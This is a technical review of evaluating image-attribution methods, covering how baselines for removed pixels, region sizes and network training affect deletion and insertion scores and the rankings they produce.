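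Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use token dropping to find cues outside the object that a network relies on. They drop each of the 196 tokens in turn and record how far the probability of the correct class falls. They divide the largest fall outside the object's bounding box by the largest fall inside it, so a ratio above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box. For photographs that all three of their models classified correctly, the average ratio was 0.64 for an ordinary transformer and 0.35 for DINO, which learned from images without labels. Ratios were high for some images with watermarks and for classes with very small objects, such as ping-pong balls.

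A high ratio doesn't always indicate a bad cue, because some bounding boxes cover only part of the object. The method also removes just one patch at a time, so it can miss evidence that several patches share, as happened with the small patches on the large tennis ball.

Kang and colleagues also ran ResNet-50 on partly masked photographs. The transformers still classified these photographs correctly when they dropped the masked tokens, but ResNet-50's predictions changed from brambling (a small bird) to crossword puzzle, from corgi to doormat, and from panda to soccer ball. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such errors happen.

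They argue that a drop in score after token dropping reflects only lost information. This may be too strong, because the score can also drop when a network trained on complete sets of 196 tokens receives a smaller set, unlike those it was trained on. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) used medical images to test attention masking, which prevents a transformer from using chosen tokens. A simple correction of the network's output scores often reduced the bias more than attention masking did, so attention masking must have left some of it.

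### The colour that covers a superpixel

LIME commonly covers each superpixel with its own average colour, which adds weaker edges than black but can leave much of the picture recognisable. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, tested this with the CNN Inception v3 on 100 ImageNet photographs. They covered each superpixel with one of six fixed colours, a random colour, or its own average colour.

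In 2024, Sokol and Flach repeated the experiment with more photographs and three more ways of choosing random colours. They divided each photograph into 5 to 40 superpixels, covered an increasing number of them and tried 100 random selections at each step. They measured the squared difference between the original top class's probability for the untouched photograph and for the covered one.

One photograph shows a sled dog that Inception v3 classified as "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 84 per cent. Sokol and Flach covered 10 of its 11 superpixels:

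| Covering colour | Probability of "Eskimo dog" |
|---|---|
| Each superpixel's own mean | 78% |
| A random colour for each superpixel | 56% |
| Black | 15% |

Filling a superpixel with its mean colour hides little because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. If the pixels in a piece of sky have brightnesses of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52, replacing them with their mean changes none of them by more than 0.02. Small superpixels are more uniform than large ones, so the mean hides even less when the image is divided into more superpixels. Superpixels also tend to follow the outlines of objects, and these outlines remain visible where neighbouring superpixels have different means, so the result looks like a mosaic of the original picture. Blurred backgrounds are especially hard to remove this way, so LIME may give them little importance even when the network relies on them.

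Across all the photographs, the mean colour changed the probability much less than the other colours, and the gap widened as the number of superpixels rose from 5 to 40. The other colours gave very similar results, although separate random colours, which preserve the boundaries between superpixels, changed the probability slightly less than a single colour did. Sokol and Flach conclude that researchers should avoid the mean colour.

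The other colours may not be interchangeable despite their similar results. Two colours can lower the probability equally on average while making different superpixels look important, as probably happened in the LIME maps in eight colours. Black can lower the probability of "Eskimo dog" both by hiding the dog and by adding evidence for something else, and the 15 per cent doesn't show how much each contributed. Sokol and Flach nevertheless take a large change in the probability as a sign that the colour removes information well.

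### Scattered pixels that beat a saliency map

Deletion scores have the same problem, and removing smaller pieces can add more edges. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, removed single pixels from ImageNet photographs and measured the output of the CNN VGG-16. They chose the pixels at random or in the order given by various attribution methods, and replaced them with zeros or noise.

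At first, removing random pixels lowered the score faster than removing the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, but this advantage shrank as more pixels were removed. Under the usual reading of a deletion test, the faster initial drop would make a random map more faithful than Grad-CAM. The plain gradient and two related methods, whose top-ranked pixels are also scattered, did better than the methods whose top-ranked pixels form connected regions.

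To test whether location still mattered, Wang and Wang removed pixels at random from only the N pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, with N between 15,000 and 30,000. The score fell faster than when they removed pixels in Grad-CAM's own order or at random from the whole image. The drop therefore depended on both where the removed pixels were and how scattered they were.

The lead over Grad-CAM's order was largest with about half of the N pixels removed, and the edges can explain why. If a share p of the pixels in a region is missing at random, about 2p(1 − p) of neighbouring pairs have one missing and one visible pixel. This share is 0.32 at p = 0.2, peaks at 0.5 when p = 0.5 and falls back to zero when the whole region is gone. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of location from that of scattering, because changing one also changes the other, but the lead peaked where it would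 if added edges caused it.

A deletion test that removes single pixels favours grainy maps over smooth ones, regardless of what the network relies on. Removing larger blocks, as Samek and colleagues did with 9 by 9 squares, reduces this advantage, but Jain and colleagues still found a strong bias with 16 by 16 squares.

### Two parts of a drop in score

The importance of a patch in an occlusion map is the sum of two differences:

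R(i) = [f(X) − f(X without patch i)] + [f(X without patch i) − f(X with patch i covered)]

The first bracket is the effect of losing the patch's content, and the second is the reaction to the replacement. Suppose a transformer gives "dog" a probability of 0.90 for the full photograph, 0.85 when it drops one patch's token, and 0.60 when black covers the same patch. The occlusion map shows an importance of 0.30, of which 0.05 comes from the lost content and 0.25 from the reaction to black. The reaction can also be negative, as when a silhouette keeps the score high. A user can estimate both parts for a transformer by running it both ways, but a standard CNN can't drop a patch, so the user sees only the total.

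A black square adds a strong edge in a bright sky and almost none in a dark shadow, so the network's reaction to the patch can vary across the same photograph. This variation can change the ranking of the saliency values, whereas a uniform reaction would raise or lower them all equally. Using the same baseline for every map doesn't prevent this.

Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias over a whole dataset by comparing how often a model predicts each class before and after random covering. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of class frequencies are identical. If a model predicts "tumour" for half of the original scans but only a fifth of the covered ones, the divergence is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.19. Errors that cancel out can go undetected, because the divergence stays at zero if as many scans change from "tumour" to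 "healthy" as from "healthy" to "tumour".

In their brain scan example, a vision transformer correctly predicted "tumour" for the complete scan but switched to "healthy" when irrelevant patches were blacked out, even though the tumour was still visible. An occlusion map based on these predictions would mark the irrelevant patches as important evidence for the tumour, which could mislead a user.

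## How far evaluation scores agree across images and settings

When a network reacts to the covering patch, the deletion score depends on the patch as well as on the saliency map. This reaction varies between photographs, so the ranking of attribution methods may vary too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) measured how much this ranking varies, using statistics from psychological testing.

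They trained a CNN on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 86 per cent of the 10,000 test images correctly. They compared four attribution methods: sensitivity (the size of the gradient at each pixel), gradient × input, a version of SHAP for deep networks, and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP that never gives a pixel negative importance. They also included a plain edge detector, which marks sudden changes in brightness and doesn't use the network.

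Tomsett and colleagues replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each image, one at a time, with either the dataset mean or random colours. The score is the average drop in the probability of the top class. A better saliency map gives a larger drop when the pixels it ranks most important are replaced first, or a smaller drop when the least important are replaced first.

When the most important pixels were replaced first, gradient × input had the best average score with mean replacement, but SHAP had the best with random colours. Sensitivity and deep Taylor decomposition tied with mean replacement, but sensitivity was ahead with random colours. Averages over 10,000 images can therefore show reversals like those between RISE and Grad-CAM on single ImageNet photographs.

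### Images as raters

An average can hide large differences between images. To measure them, Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which researchers normally use to check whether several people who label the same material agree. Here each image plays the part of a rater. It ranks the attribution methods by the scores of their maps for that image, and alpha measures how similar these rankings are:

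α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if all images give the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. It is negative if the rankings disagree more than expected by chance.

Suppose two images rank three methods in the order A, B, C and a third image ranks them B, A, C. Method A has the ranks 1, 1 and 2, which differ by 0, 1 and 1 across the three pairs of images, so its average squared difference is 2/3. The average is also 2/3 for B and 0 for C, and the mean over the three methods is D_o = 0.44. The nine ranks are three 1s, three 2s and three 3s, and two of them drawn at random have an average squared difference of 1.5. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.44/1.5, or 0.70. With thousands of images and no ties, alpha calculated this way is almost equal to the average rank correlation between two images.

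The table shows alpha after 100 removals. In the single-pixel test, Tomsett and colleagues replaced one pixel at a time, restoring each before replacing the next, and correlated the drops in the score with the pixels' importance.

| Test | Mean, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Mean, without | Random colours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
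| Least important first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single pixels | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Researchers often treat an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value here is 0.48. Much of that agreement comes from the edge detector. If the edge detector ranked last on every image and the other four methods ranked in random order, alpha would be 0.5. Without the edge detector, the highest value falls to 0.37, so the rankings of the four real methods agree only weakly across images.

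Random colours lowered alpha when the most important pixels were replaced first, probably because they add random variation to each image's score. Averaging over several random fills per image, as Samek and colleagues did, should reduce this effect.

Tomsett and colleagues conclude that average scores do not reliably predict how faithful each method's maps will be on future images. This is true for a single image, but the average over a large new set can still be predictable. Suppose SHAP beats another method on 55 per cent of 10,000 images. The standard error is half a percentage point, so the lead is almost certainly not due to chance, but SHAP's map still has only a 55 per cent chance of scoring better on a single new image.

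A low alpha can also occur when the test is sound. Human raters usually judge the same material, whereas each image here has its own set of maps. SHAP may be more faithful for some images and gradient × input for others, in which case even a perfect test would have a low alpha.

### Why the edge detector did well

When the least important pixels were replaced first, the ranking was nearly the reverse. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, SHAP came third and gradient × input came last. This order was the same for both replacements.

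One reason is that the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition give low importance to large areas of one colour. Replacing pixels in a plain sky with the mean removes little information, so the network's class score hardly falls. The edge detector gives the same map for every network and every class, so its high evaluation score can't show that it has found what this network depends on. Its map can still be partly right for a CNN that relies on outlines.

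Mean replacement also leaves edges visible. In a row of pixels with brightnesses 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, an edge detector marks the middle two. Replacing both with a mean of 0.5 gives 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, which turns one step of 0.8 into two steps of 0.4. If the edge continues through the rows above and below, their marked pixels get the same 0.5, so the outline survives with less contrast. Random colours differ from row to row, which breaks up the outline. This fits the results, in which both edge-like maps scored better with random colours than with the mean when the most important pixels were replaced first.

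The other reason is that gradient × input and SHAP give some pixels negative importance, marking them as evidence against the class. The reverse order removes these pixels first, which should raise the class probability if the map is right. But the network gave 59 per cent of the test images a probability above 0.99, so it could hardly rise, while any harm from the replacement still lowers the score. Both methods did worse than a random order on the full test set, but better than random on the 1,600 images with a probability of 0.8 or less.

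Stopping after 100 pixels also affects the results, because one order then tests only the top tenth of the map and the other only the bottom tenth. A map can be accurate in one of these parts but not the other. A later benchmark combines both orders in one symmetric score.

### Different tests on the same maps

Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether two tests agree on which images a method explains well. The table shows the rank correlation between the tests' scores across images for each kind of map.

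| Tests compared | Sensitivity | Gradient × input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first: mean and random colours | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Mean colour: most and least important first | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Mean colour: single pixels and most important first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The tests in the top row remove the same pixels in the same order and differ only in the replacement colour. Their correlations were the most consistent, but changing the colour still reordered many of the images.

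In the middle row, a large drop is good in one test and bad in the other, so the raw scores should correlate negatively if both tests measure the same quality. The paper doesn't mention reversing the sign. If the correlation uses the raw scores, the 0.77 for SHAP means that images with good scores in one test tended to have bad scores in the other. A likely explanation is that the network's output falls easily on some images whichever pixels are removed first. The scores would then partly measure how fragile the prediction is.

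*DocXEval* (2026) compared the method rankings from several faithfulness tests on models that process documents. One test correlated with others at about 0.5 to 0.65, while two had no correlation with the rest. Based on the work of Tomsett and colleagues, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that researchers use several different tests and report where they disagree.

### Searching for a favourable setting

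When tests disagree, researchers can also choose among the results. Wickstrøm and colleagues found that their ranking on MNIST changed when they replaced uniform noise with blur. They also used optimisation to search for settings that favour a chosen method in a deletion-type test, where lower scores are better.

They took the options from the published literature so that readers would have no reason to object to them. For the small images, the search could remove 14, 28 or 56 pixels per step, replace them with Gaussian noise, uniform noise or blur, and either normalise the map's values or leave them unchanged, which gives 18 settings.

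One version of the search minimises a single method's score. On MNIST, it lowered LRP's score from 25.20 to 7.86. Some of this drop may be an artefact, because the size of the scores suggests that they are plain sums over the removal steps. If so, doubling the step size from 28 to 56 pixels would roughly halve any map's score, because a 28 by 28 image would take 14 steps instead of 28.

The other version looks for a setting in which the chosen method does well compared with its competitors. It was most successful on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays:

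| Method the search favoured | LRP | Saliency | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting setting) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Scores can't be compared between rows with different numbers of steps, but within each row the favoured method scores best. A researcher could therefore present any of the three methods as the most faithful without using an unusual setting. Some leads are small, such as Kernel SHAP's 0.40 over Saliency in the last row.

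The search was less successful elsewhere. In eight attempts across the four datasets, it moved a trailing method into first place three times, once on MNIST and twice on the X-rays. On 100 ImageNet photographs, Saliency stayed first whichever method the search was set to favour. The failed attempts don't rule out such a setting, because the search maximises a difference in scores, not a method's rank.

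*Does Explainability Transfer?* describes the same problem occurring when no one intends to manipulate the results. It attributes conflicting findings to papers using different baselines, datasets and masking thresholds, which means their results cannot be reliably compared.

### Mean Resilience Rank

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose averaging each method's rank over all accepted settings instead of reporting its score from one setting. In each setting, the method with the lowest score gets rank 0, the next gets 1, and so on. The Mean Resilience Rank is a method's average rank divided by the number of methods. A lower value is better if the evaluation treats lower scores as better.

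With just uniform noise and blur on MNIST, Saliency has ranks 0 and 1, LRP has 2 and 0, and Kernel SHAP has 1 and 2. Their averages divided by three are 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50, so Saliency does best. Over the full set of settings, the order changes:

| Dataset | LRP | Saliency | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
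| PneumoniaMNIST | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| ImageNet | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| All | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The ImageNet row is surprising because Saliency ranked first in the starting setting and in every setting the search chose, yet its value is 0.41. This corresponds to an average rank of 1.23 on a scale from 0 (first) to 2 (last), so Saliency can have ranked first in at most 38 per cent of the settings. The ImageNet ranking therefore depends on the settings more than the search suggests. However, the printed standard deviations may be unreliable. LRP's is 0.00 on ImageNet, which would mean that its rank never changed, but its value would then be exactly 0, 0.33 or 0.67, and it is 0.26.

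The procedure limits what a researcher can gain by publishing one lucky setting, but the researcher still chooses which settings to include. If they include uniform noise once and three strengths of blur that all give the same ranking, LRP improves from 0.33 to 0.17 on the MNIST example and Saliency worsens from 0.17 to 0.25, which reverses their order. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen set of settings can make manipulation easier.

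They name two other drawbacks: running every method under every setting takes a lot of computation, and values from different studies can't be compared because the ranks depend on which methods are included. Ranks also ignore the size of the gap between methods, so the 0.40 gap between Kernel SHAP and Saliency on the X-rays counts as much as a gap of 10 would.

Some rankings are harder to change. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) scored three methods on ConvNeXt, a newer CNN, by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, so a higher result is better.

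| Replacement | Integrated gradients | RISE | Ra-NEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.138 | 0.266 | 0.429 |
| Zero | 0.191 | 0.267 | 0.466 |
| Blur | 0.160 | 0.198 | 0.261 |

The methods rank in the same order in every row, but Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrinks from 0.199 with zero to 0.063 with blur. Ra-NEM, the paper's own method, trains a second network to produce maps that do well on this kind of score, using all three replacements during training. Its first place therefore shows that the training worked, but is weak evidence that its maps are more faithful in any other sense. The stable order of RISE and integrated gradients is more informative, since neither was trained to do well on this score.

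### Satellite and aerial images

Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, examined the same problems in networks that label types of land in images. These images have no background, and one type of land can fill most of the picture. In one example, a black patch over farmland raised the probability of "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99. The probability was still 0.38 when most of the pixels were black. The visible fields contain the same evidence as the hidden ones, so removing a few important pixels changes little.

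Choosing a neutral colour is also harder for satellite images, which can have ten or more channels, including some that record light people can't see. Near-infrared channels always receive some radiation, so zero doesn't represent an ordinary dark surface in them.

Klotz and colleagues checked the evaluation scores with MetaQuantus, a procedure described in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023). MetaQuantus adds noise to the image or to the network's weights. If the noise is too weak to change the predicted class, the evaluation scores and the ranking of methods should stay about the same. If it's strong enough to change the class, the scores should change and the original map should score higher than the disrupted one. The result is the average of four measurements, and a perfect result is 1.

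For a deletion-type test that removes whole segments, called IROF, they compared four settings on ten-channel satellite images:

| Order of removal | Replacement | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Least important first | Mean | 0.75 |
| Most important first | Mean | 0.64 |
| Most important first | Black | 0.61 |
| Most important first | Uniform noise | 0.58 |

The removal order made a difference of 0.11, and the replacement at most 0.06. Klotz and colleagues recommend removing the least important segments first and replacing them with the mean. But in the CIFAR-10 experiment, this order had a lower alpha under mean replacement (0.24) than removing the most important segments first (0.48), and it gave the edge detector one of the best scores. The two studies use different images and define consistency differently, so neither shows which order is better in general.

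The average of four measurements can also hide a failure. In the main test on the same satellite images, IROF scored only 0.01 on the requirement that the original map beat the disrupted one. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to predictions that hardly change when important segments are removed. But if IROF didn't respond to the disruption, the original map should win about half the time, unless there were many ties. A score near zero suggests that the disrupted map nearly always won.

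### Reliable scores that measure the wrong thing

Reliability is how consistently a test gives the same result, and validity is whether it measures what it's supposed to measure. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a test must be reliable to be valid, but that reliability alone doesn't make it valid.

A deletion test can rank occlusion maps consistently across images and still reverse that ranking when its baseline changes. With a linear classifier, each map scores best on the deletion test that uses its own baseline. Suppose a researcher compares maps made with black and white baselines on many images, with no ties. If the test uses black, the black map ranks first on every image, so alpha, the measure of reliability, is 1. If the test uses white, the white map ranks first on every image, and alpha is again 1.

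Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, evaluated maps without replacing any pixels. They put four photographs in a 2 by 2 mosaic, two of them from the class being explained, and calculated the share of a map's positive importance that fell on those two. For ResNet-50, alpha was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on mosaics from all ImageNet classes, both well above the values on CIFAR-10. For VGG11, an older CNN, it was 0.56 on both types of mosaic. Fresz and colleagues note that a map with a single important pixel in the right photograph would get a perfect score while giving the user almost no information.

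Sensitivity, another of their scores, reached an alpha of 0.98 on mosaics of two similar breeds of mountain dog, while the share of correctly placed importance had an alpha of only 0.24 for the same four methods. Sensitivity takes all the importance, positive and negative, that a map gives to the photographs of the right class, and measures what share of it is positive. A map that is positive everywhere therefore gets a perfect score, wherever the dog is. The consistent ranking of the methods probably reflects how often each one gives negative values.

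Similarly, in the satellite study, average sensitivity, which measures how little a map changes when the image changes slightly, had one of the highest consistency scores (0.68), but it ranked a map of random numbers first on two of the three datasets. The two faithfulness scores were less consistent (0.56 and 0.60), but both ranked the random map last on all three datasets. Choosing among these tests by consistency alone would have favoured average sensitivity, even though it failed this check.

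Hedström and colleagues explain that researchers test a score's reliability instead of its validity because checking validity would require the correct map, which nobody has for a neural network. Even if a researcher builds images in which only one object matters, the network may have learned to use something else. Hedström and colleagues argue that finding the correct map would require perfect knowledge of the model.

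Even when every weight of a model is known, as in the three-pixel classifier, the correct occlusion map depends on the baseline. Black, grey and white give three different maps, each correct for its own baseline. A researcher therefore has to specify what replaces a missing pixel before there is a correct map to compare a test with.

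## Forty ways of removing pixels compared on one benchmark

Blücher and colleagues measured how much the replacement for removed pixels affects a ranking of attribution methods. They ran 40 versions of the same comparison, keeping the photographs and attribution methods fixed and changing only the network and the way of removing pixels. They then proposed a score meant to rank the methods the same way in every version.

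### Five replacements, four region counts and two networks

The test divided each photograph into 25, 100, 500 or 5,000 regions. On a 224 by 224 image, this means about 2,000 pixels per region at one extreme and 10 at the other. The test filled removed regions in one of five ways:

| Replacement | What fills a removed region |
|---|---|
| Mean colour | The average colour of the dataset |
| Training image | Content from a randomly chosen training photograph |
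| Photo colour | One flat colour drawn from the photograph itself |
| Automatic fill | Content calculated from the surrounding pixels |
| Diffusion | New content from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a realistic image step by step |

With two versions of ResNet-50, this gives 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 setups. In each, Blücher and colleagues ranked six attribution methods and a random map on 100 ImageNet photographs. The methods were the plain gradient and integrated gradients, each with and without averaging over noisy copies, plus gradient × input and LRP. They calculated a region's importance as the average importance of its pixels.

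### How long the network recognises the photograph

To compare the setups, they defined the R-OMS (reference out-of-model-scope) score. It is the average probability of the original class as regions are removed in random order, calculated as follows.

1. Run the network on the complete photograph and note its top class.
2. Replace the regions one at a time in random order, recording the probability of that class after each step.
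3. Average these probabilities over all steps, from the complete photograph to the fully replaced one, and then over many photographs.

If a photograph has four regions and the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and 0 as they are removed, the average of the five values is 0.42. R-OMS is the deletion score of a random map, so measuring it requires no attribution method.

Blücher and colleagues consider a replacement more reliable if its R-OMS is high, because the network can still use what remains of the photograph. Sokol and Flach instead took a large change in the probability as a good sign. Both interpretations can fail, because a fill that restored the original pixels would have the highest R-OMS without removing anything. A fill with strong evidence for another class would have a low R-OMS even if it covered only empty sky.

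Diffusion had the highest R-OMS on both networks. Filling with pieces of training images gave a low R-OMS because the pieces, although natural-looking, contradict the rest of the picture. A vision transformer allows a check on diffusion because it can drop tokens instead of filling them. Its R-OMS and internal features were similar with dropped tokens and with diffusion. This supports diffusion as a replacement, though Picard and colleagues object that a generative model can restore the cue that the test is supposed to remove.

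Blücher and colleagues also varied one choice at a time and measured the gap between the highest and lowest R-OMS:

| Choice varied | Typical variation in R-OMS |
|---|---|
| Replacement | 0.188 |
| Number of regions | 0.074 |
| Network | 0.055 |
| Shape of the regions | 0.037 |

The choice of replacement mattered most, but its effect depended on the number of regions. Replacing pixels with the mean colour, photo colours or training images gave a higher R-OMS with a few large regions, probably because many small patches add more edges. The automatic fill and diffusion did better with small regions. When half of a photograph is missing in small pieces, every gap has visible pixels nearby, whereas filling a large gap may require inventing a whole object.

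Blücher and colleagues compared squares, superpixels and regions that follow object outlines, using photographs with about 75 regions each. Object-shaped regions raised the R-OMS of the three simpler replacements, probably because the silhouette still showed what was missing. The same regions lowered it for the automatic fill and diffusion, which had trouble blending such shapes into their surroundings. Since shape mattered least, they see little reason to compute object-shaped regions.

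### Why two ResNet-50s react differently to flat patches

The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture but different training. One is the standard version from the torchvision software library. The other uses the training recipe from *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021), which reached 80.4 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.1 per cent for the standard version. The newer network tolerates flat patches better, and its general response to the replacements resembles a vision transformer's.

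The likely reason is what each network saw during training. The standard recipe crops and mirrors photographs, so the network rarely sees a flat block in the middle of a scene. The newer recipe adds three kinds of alteration:

- RandAugment applies random distortions. Some of them, such as shifts and rotations, leave empty strips that the software fills with a flat colour.
- CutMix replaces a rectangle in one photograph with a piece of another.
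- Mixup blends two whole photographs.

Wightman and colleagues train the network to predict both classes when an image combines two photographs. If part of a car covers half of a dog, "dog" is still a correct label. This trains the network to recognise objects from their visible parts and to ignore straight edges unrelated to them.

This training helps less when the test fills regions with pieces of other photographs, because a piece of a car, unlike a flat patch, is evidence for "car" and can draw probability away from "dog". The newer recipe also changes the loss function, the optimiser and the length of training, so comparing two trained networks can't show which change caused the difference.

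Missingness bias therefore depends on a network's training as well as its architecture, so results from two papers that both test "ResNet-50" may not be comparable. The network's figure of 0.055 may also understate the effect with flat patches, because only one of the five setups behind it used a flat colour.

### Seventeen rankings in one order, twenty-three in the other

Across the 40 setups, Blücher and colleagues found 17 different rankings when they removed the most important regions first (deletion) and 23 when they removed the least important first (insertion). Three of the methods show how the results can conflict:

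| Place | Training image, deletion | Training image, insertion | Diffusion, deletion | Diffusion, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Integrated gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated gradients |
| Second | LRP | Gradient | Gradient | LRP |
| Third | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients | Gradient |

Integrated gradients ranks first in two of these tests and last in the other two. Changing only the replacement or only the order of removal switches it between first and last, but changing both leaves its rank the same.

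R-OMS helps explain this pattern. Deletion rankings agreed best when R-OMS was high, while insertion rankings agreed best when it was low to medium. A random map has a deletion score equal to R-OMS, and no deletion score can fall below zero, so no method can beat the random map by more than R-OMS. For insertion, the largest possible lead is 1 − R-OMS. If R-OMS is 0.1, a perfect map can beat a random one by 0.9 on insertion but by only 0.1 on deletion, so small errors can easily change the deletion ranking.

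The measured gaps between methods fit this explanation. Their average size correlated with R-OMS at 0.88 for deletion and −0.92 for insertion. In the setups with the lowest R-OMS, the random map beat established methods on both tests.

Blücher and colleagues also tested how well R-OMS predicts whether a setup gives the most common ranking. For deletion, the correlation was 0.79, higher than for the replacement or the number of regions (0.57 each). For insertion, it was 0.45, and the number of regions was a better predictor (0.53). The most common ranking among these 40 setups isn't known to be correct, and a different selection of replacements could change it.

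The counts of 17 and 23 also need caution. Seven maps can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and swapping two nearly equal methods counts as a new ranking, just as reversing the whole list does. With only 100 photographs, some of these swaps may be due to chance.

### The area between the two curves

The symmetric relevance gain (SRG) combines deletion and insertion. It starts from a map's lead over a random map on each test, where R is the R-OMS score:

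deletion gain = R − deletion

insertion gain = insertion − R

Adding the two gains cancels R:

SRG = (R − deletion) + (insertion − R) = insertion − deletion

On a graph, the SRG is the area between the two curves. Suppose R is 0.30, and a map has a deletion score of 0.15 and an insertion score of 0.55. Its deletion gain is 0.15 and its insertion gain is 0.25, so its SRG is their sum, 0.40. The highest possible SRG is R + (1 − R) = 1, whatever replaces the removed pixels. A random map has an expected SRG of zero, because reversing a random order gives another random order.

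The difference measure wasn't new. Blücher and colleagues note that Samek and colleagues had discussed a similar one in an appendix, and Pihlgren and Främling also subtracted deletion from insertion. Blücher and colleagues added the argument about the random map and the test across 40 setups.

SRG reduced the number of rankings to seven. The remaining disagreements were between methods next to each other in the ranking or near the bottom. The scores also varied less across setups. For LRP, the variance was 0.0110 for the deletion gain, 0.0128 for the insertion gain and 0.0005 for SRG, so the standard deviation fell to about a fifth. Because SRG is the sum of the two gains, a variance this small means that their correlation was about −0.98. When one gain rose, the other fell by almost the same amount.

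The SRG rankings agree more because SRG combines two tests that work best under opposite conditions. When R is low, insertion has larger gaps between methods and largely determines the SRG ranking, while deletion contributes more when R is high. In the table of three methods, insertion with training images (low R) and deletion with diffusion (high R) give the same order, so SRG tends to give that order with both replacements. The cancellation of R doesn't by itself explain the agreement, because R is the same for every method within one setup and subtracting it can't change a ranking.

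SRG doesn't remove the dependence on the baseline in a linear model. There, the deletion and insertion scores of all maps have the same sum, so subtracting one from the other ranks the maps exactly as deletion does. For the three-pixel classifier, adding up the gaps between the two curves gives:

| Replacement in the test | Black map | Grey and white maps |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.6 | −2.0 |
| White | −3.4 | 4.0 |

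Each map still scores best under its own baseline, so the seven rankings are an empirical result for these methods and networks. Picard and colleagues later tested more baselines and attribution methods and found that SRG rankings still changed with the baseline.

### Comparing a map with its reverse

*Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, AAAI 2025) starts from a different question, whether a map is good compared with other possible maps of the same image, and arrives at nearly the same calculation. An insertion score of 0.6 is impressive if most random orders score 0.3, but not if most also score 0.6.

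Their Quality Gap Estimate (QGE) is a map's score minus the score of the same map with its ranking reversed. They mainly used an insertion test called pixel-flipping. Reversing the ranking turns it into a deletion test, so QGE here is insertion minus deletion, the same as SRG. Unlike SRG, QGE also works with other scores, such as how well a map locates an object.

The usual alternative is to subtract the score of one random order, which adds noise because that order may happen to be good or bad. Subtracting the average of many random orders is more accurate but takes more computation. Eiras-Franco and colleagues compared these options on two datasets small enough to score every possible order, one with 10 inputs (3,628,800 orders) and one with 9 (362,880 orders).

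QGE ranked 85 per cent of pairs in the same order as the original score on the first dataset and 87 per cent on the second. Subtracting an average over random orders did as well only with more than six random orders, whereas QGE needs one extra evaluation. QGE was centred on zero because reversing a map changes only the sign of its QGE, so a positive value indicates a better-than-average map.

QGE's advantage over a single random order also appeared on ImageNet. For ResNet-50, QGE raised Kendall's rank correlation with the original score by 0.150 with blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, but by only 0.019 with single pixels. On MetaQuantus, the reliability check that Klotz and colleagues used for satellite images, QGE scored 0.849 for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, compared with 0.634 for subtracting one random order. On small pictures of clothing, QGE scored 0.801, compared with 0.579. The two localisation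 scores in the same test hardly changed.

These results support using both ends of the ranking, but they don't show that doing so makes the choice of replacement values matter less. The pixel-flipping tests replaced pixels with zeros, and only the tests on a few small models also tried average values. Eiras-Franco and colleagues also treat agreement with the original one-sided score as a benefit. In Blücher and colleagues' setups, one-sided scores often contradicted each other, and SRG was useful partly because it differed from them.

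### How much a matching replacement helps

None of the six methods in the 40 setups makes its maps by covering regions, so none could match the test's replacement. The losses of up to 0.072 from a mismatch, mentioned earlier, come from a separate experiment with Shapley values. Its full results show which replacements transfer well to other tests. The table gives the SRG that each kind of map loses compared with the matching map, in thousandths:

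| Replacement in the test | Mean-colour maps | Training-image maps | Photo-colour maps | Automatic-fill maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0 | 1.0 | 10.6 | 43.5 |
| Training image | 65.2 | 0 | 60.9 | 72.4 |
| Photo colour | 6.6 | −1.5 | 0 | 35.8 |
| Automatic fill | 70.1 | 47.6 | 62.1 | 0 |

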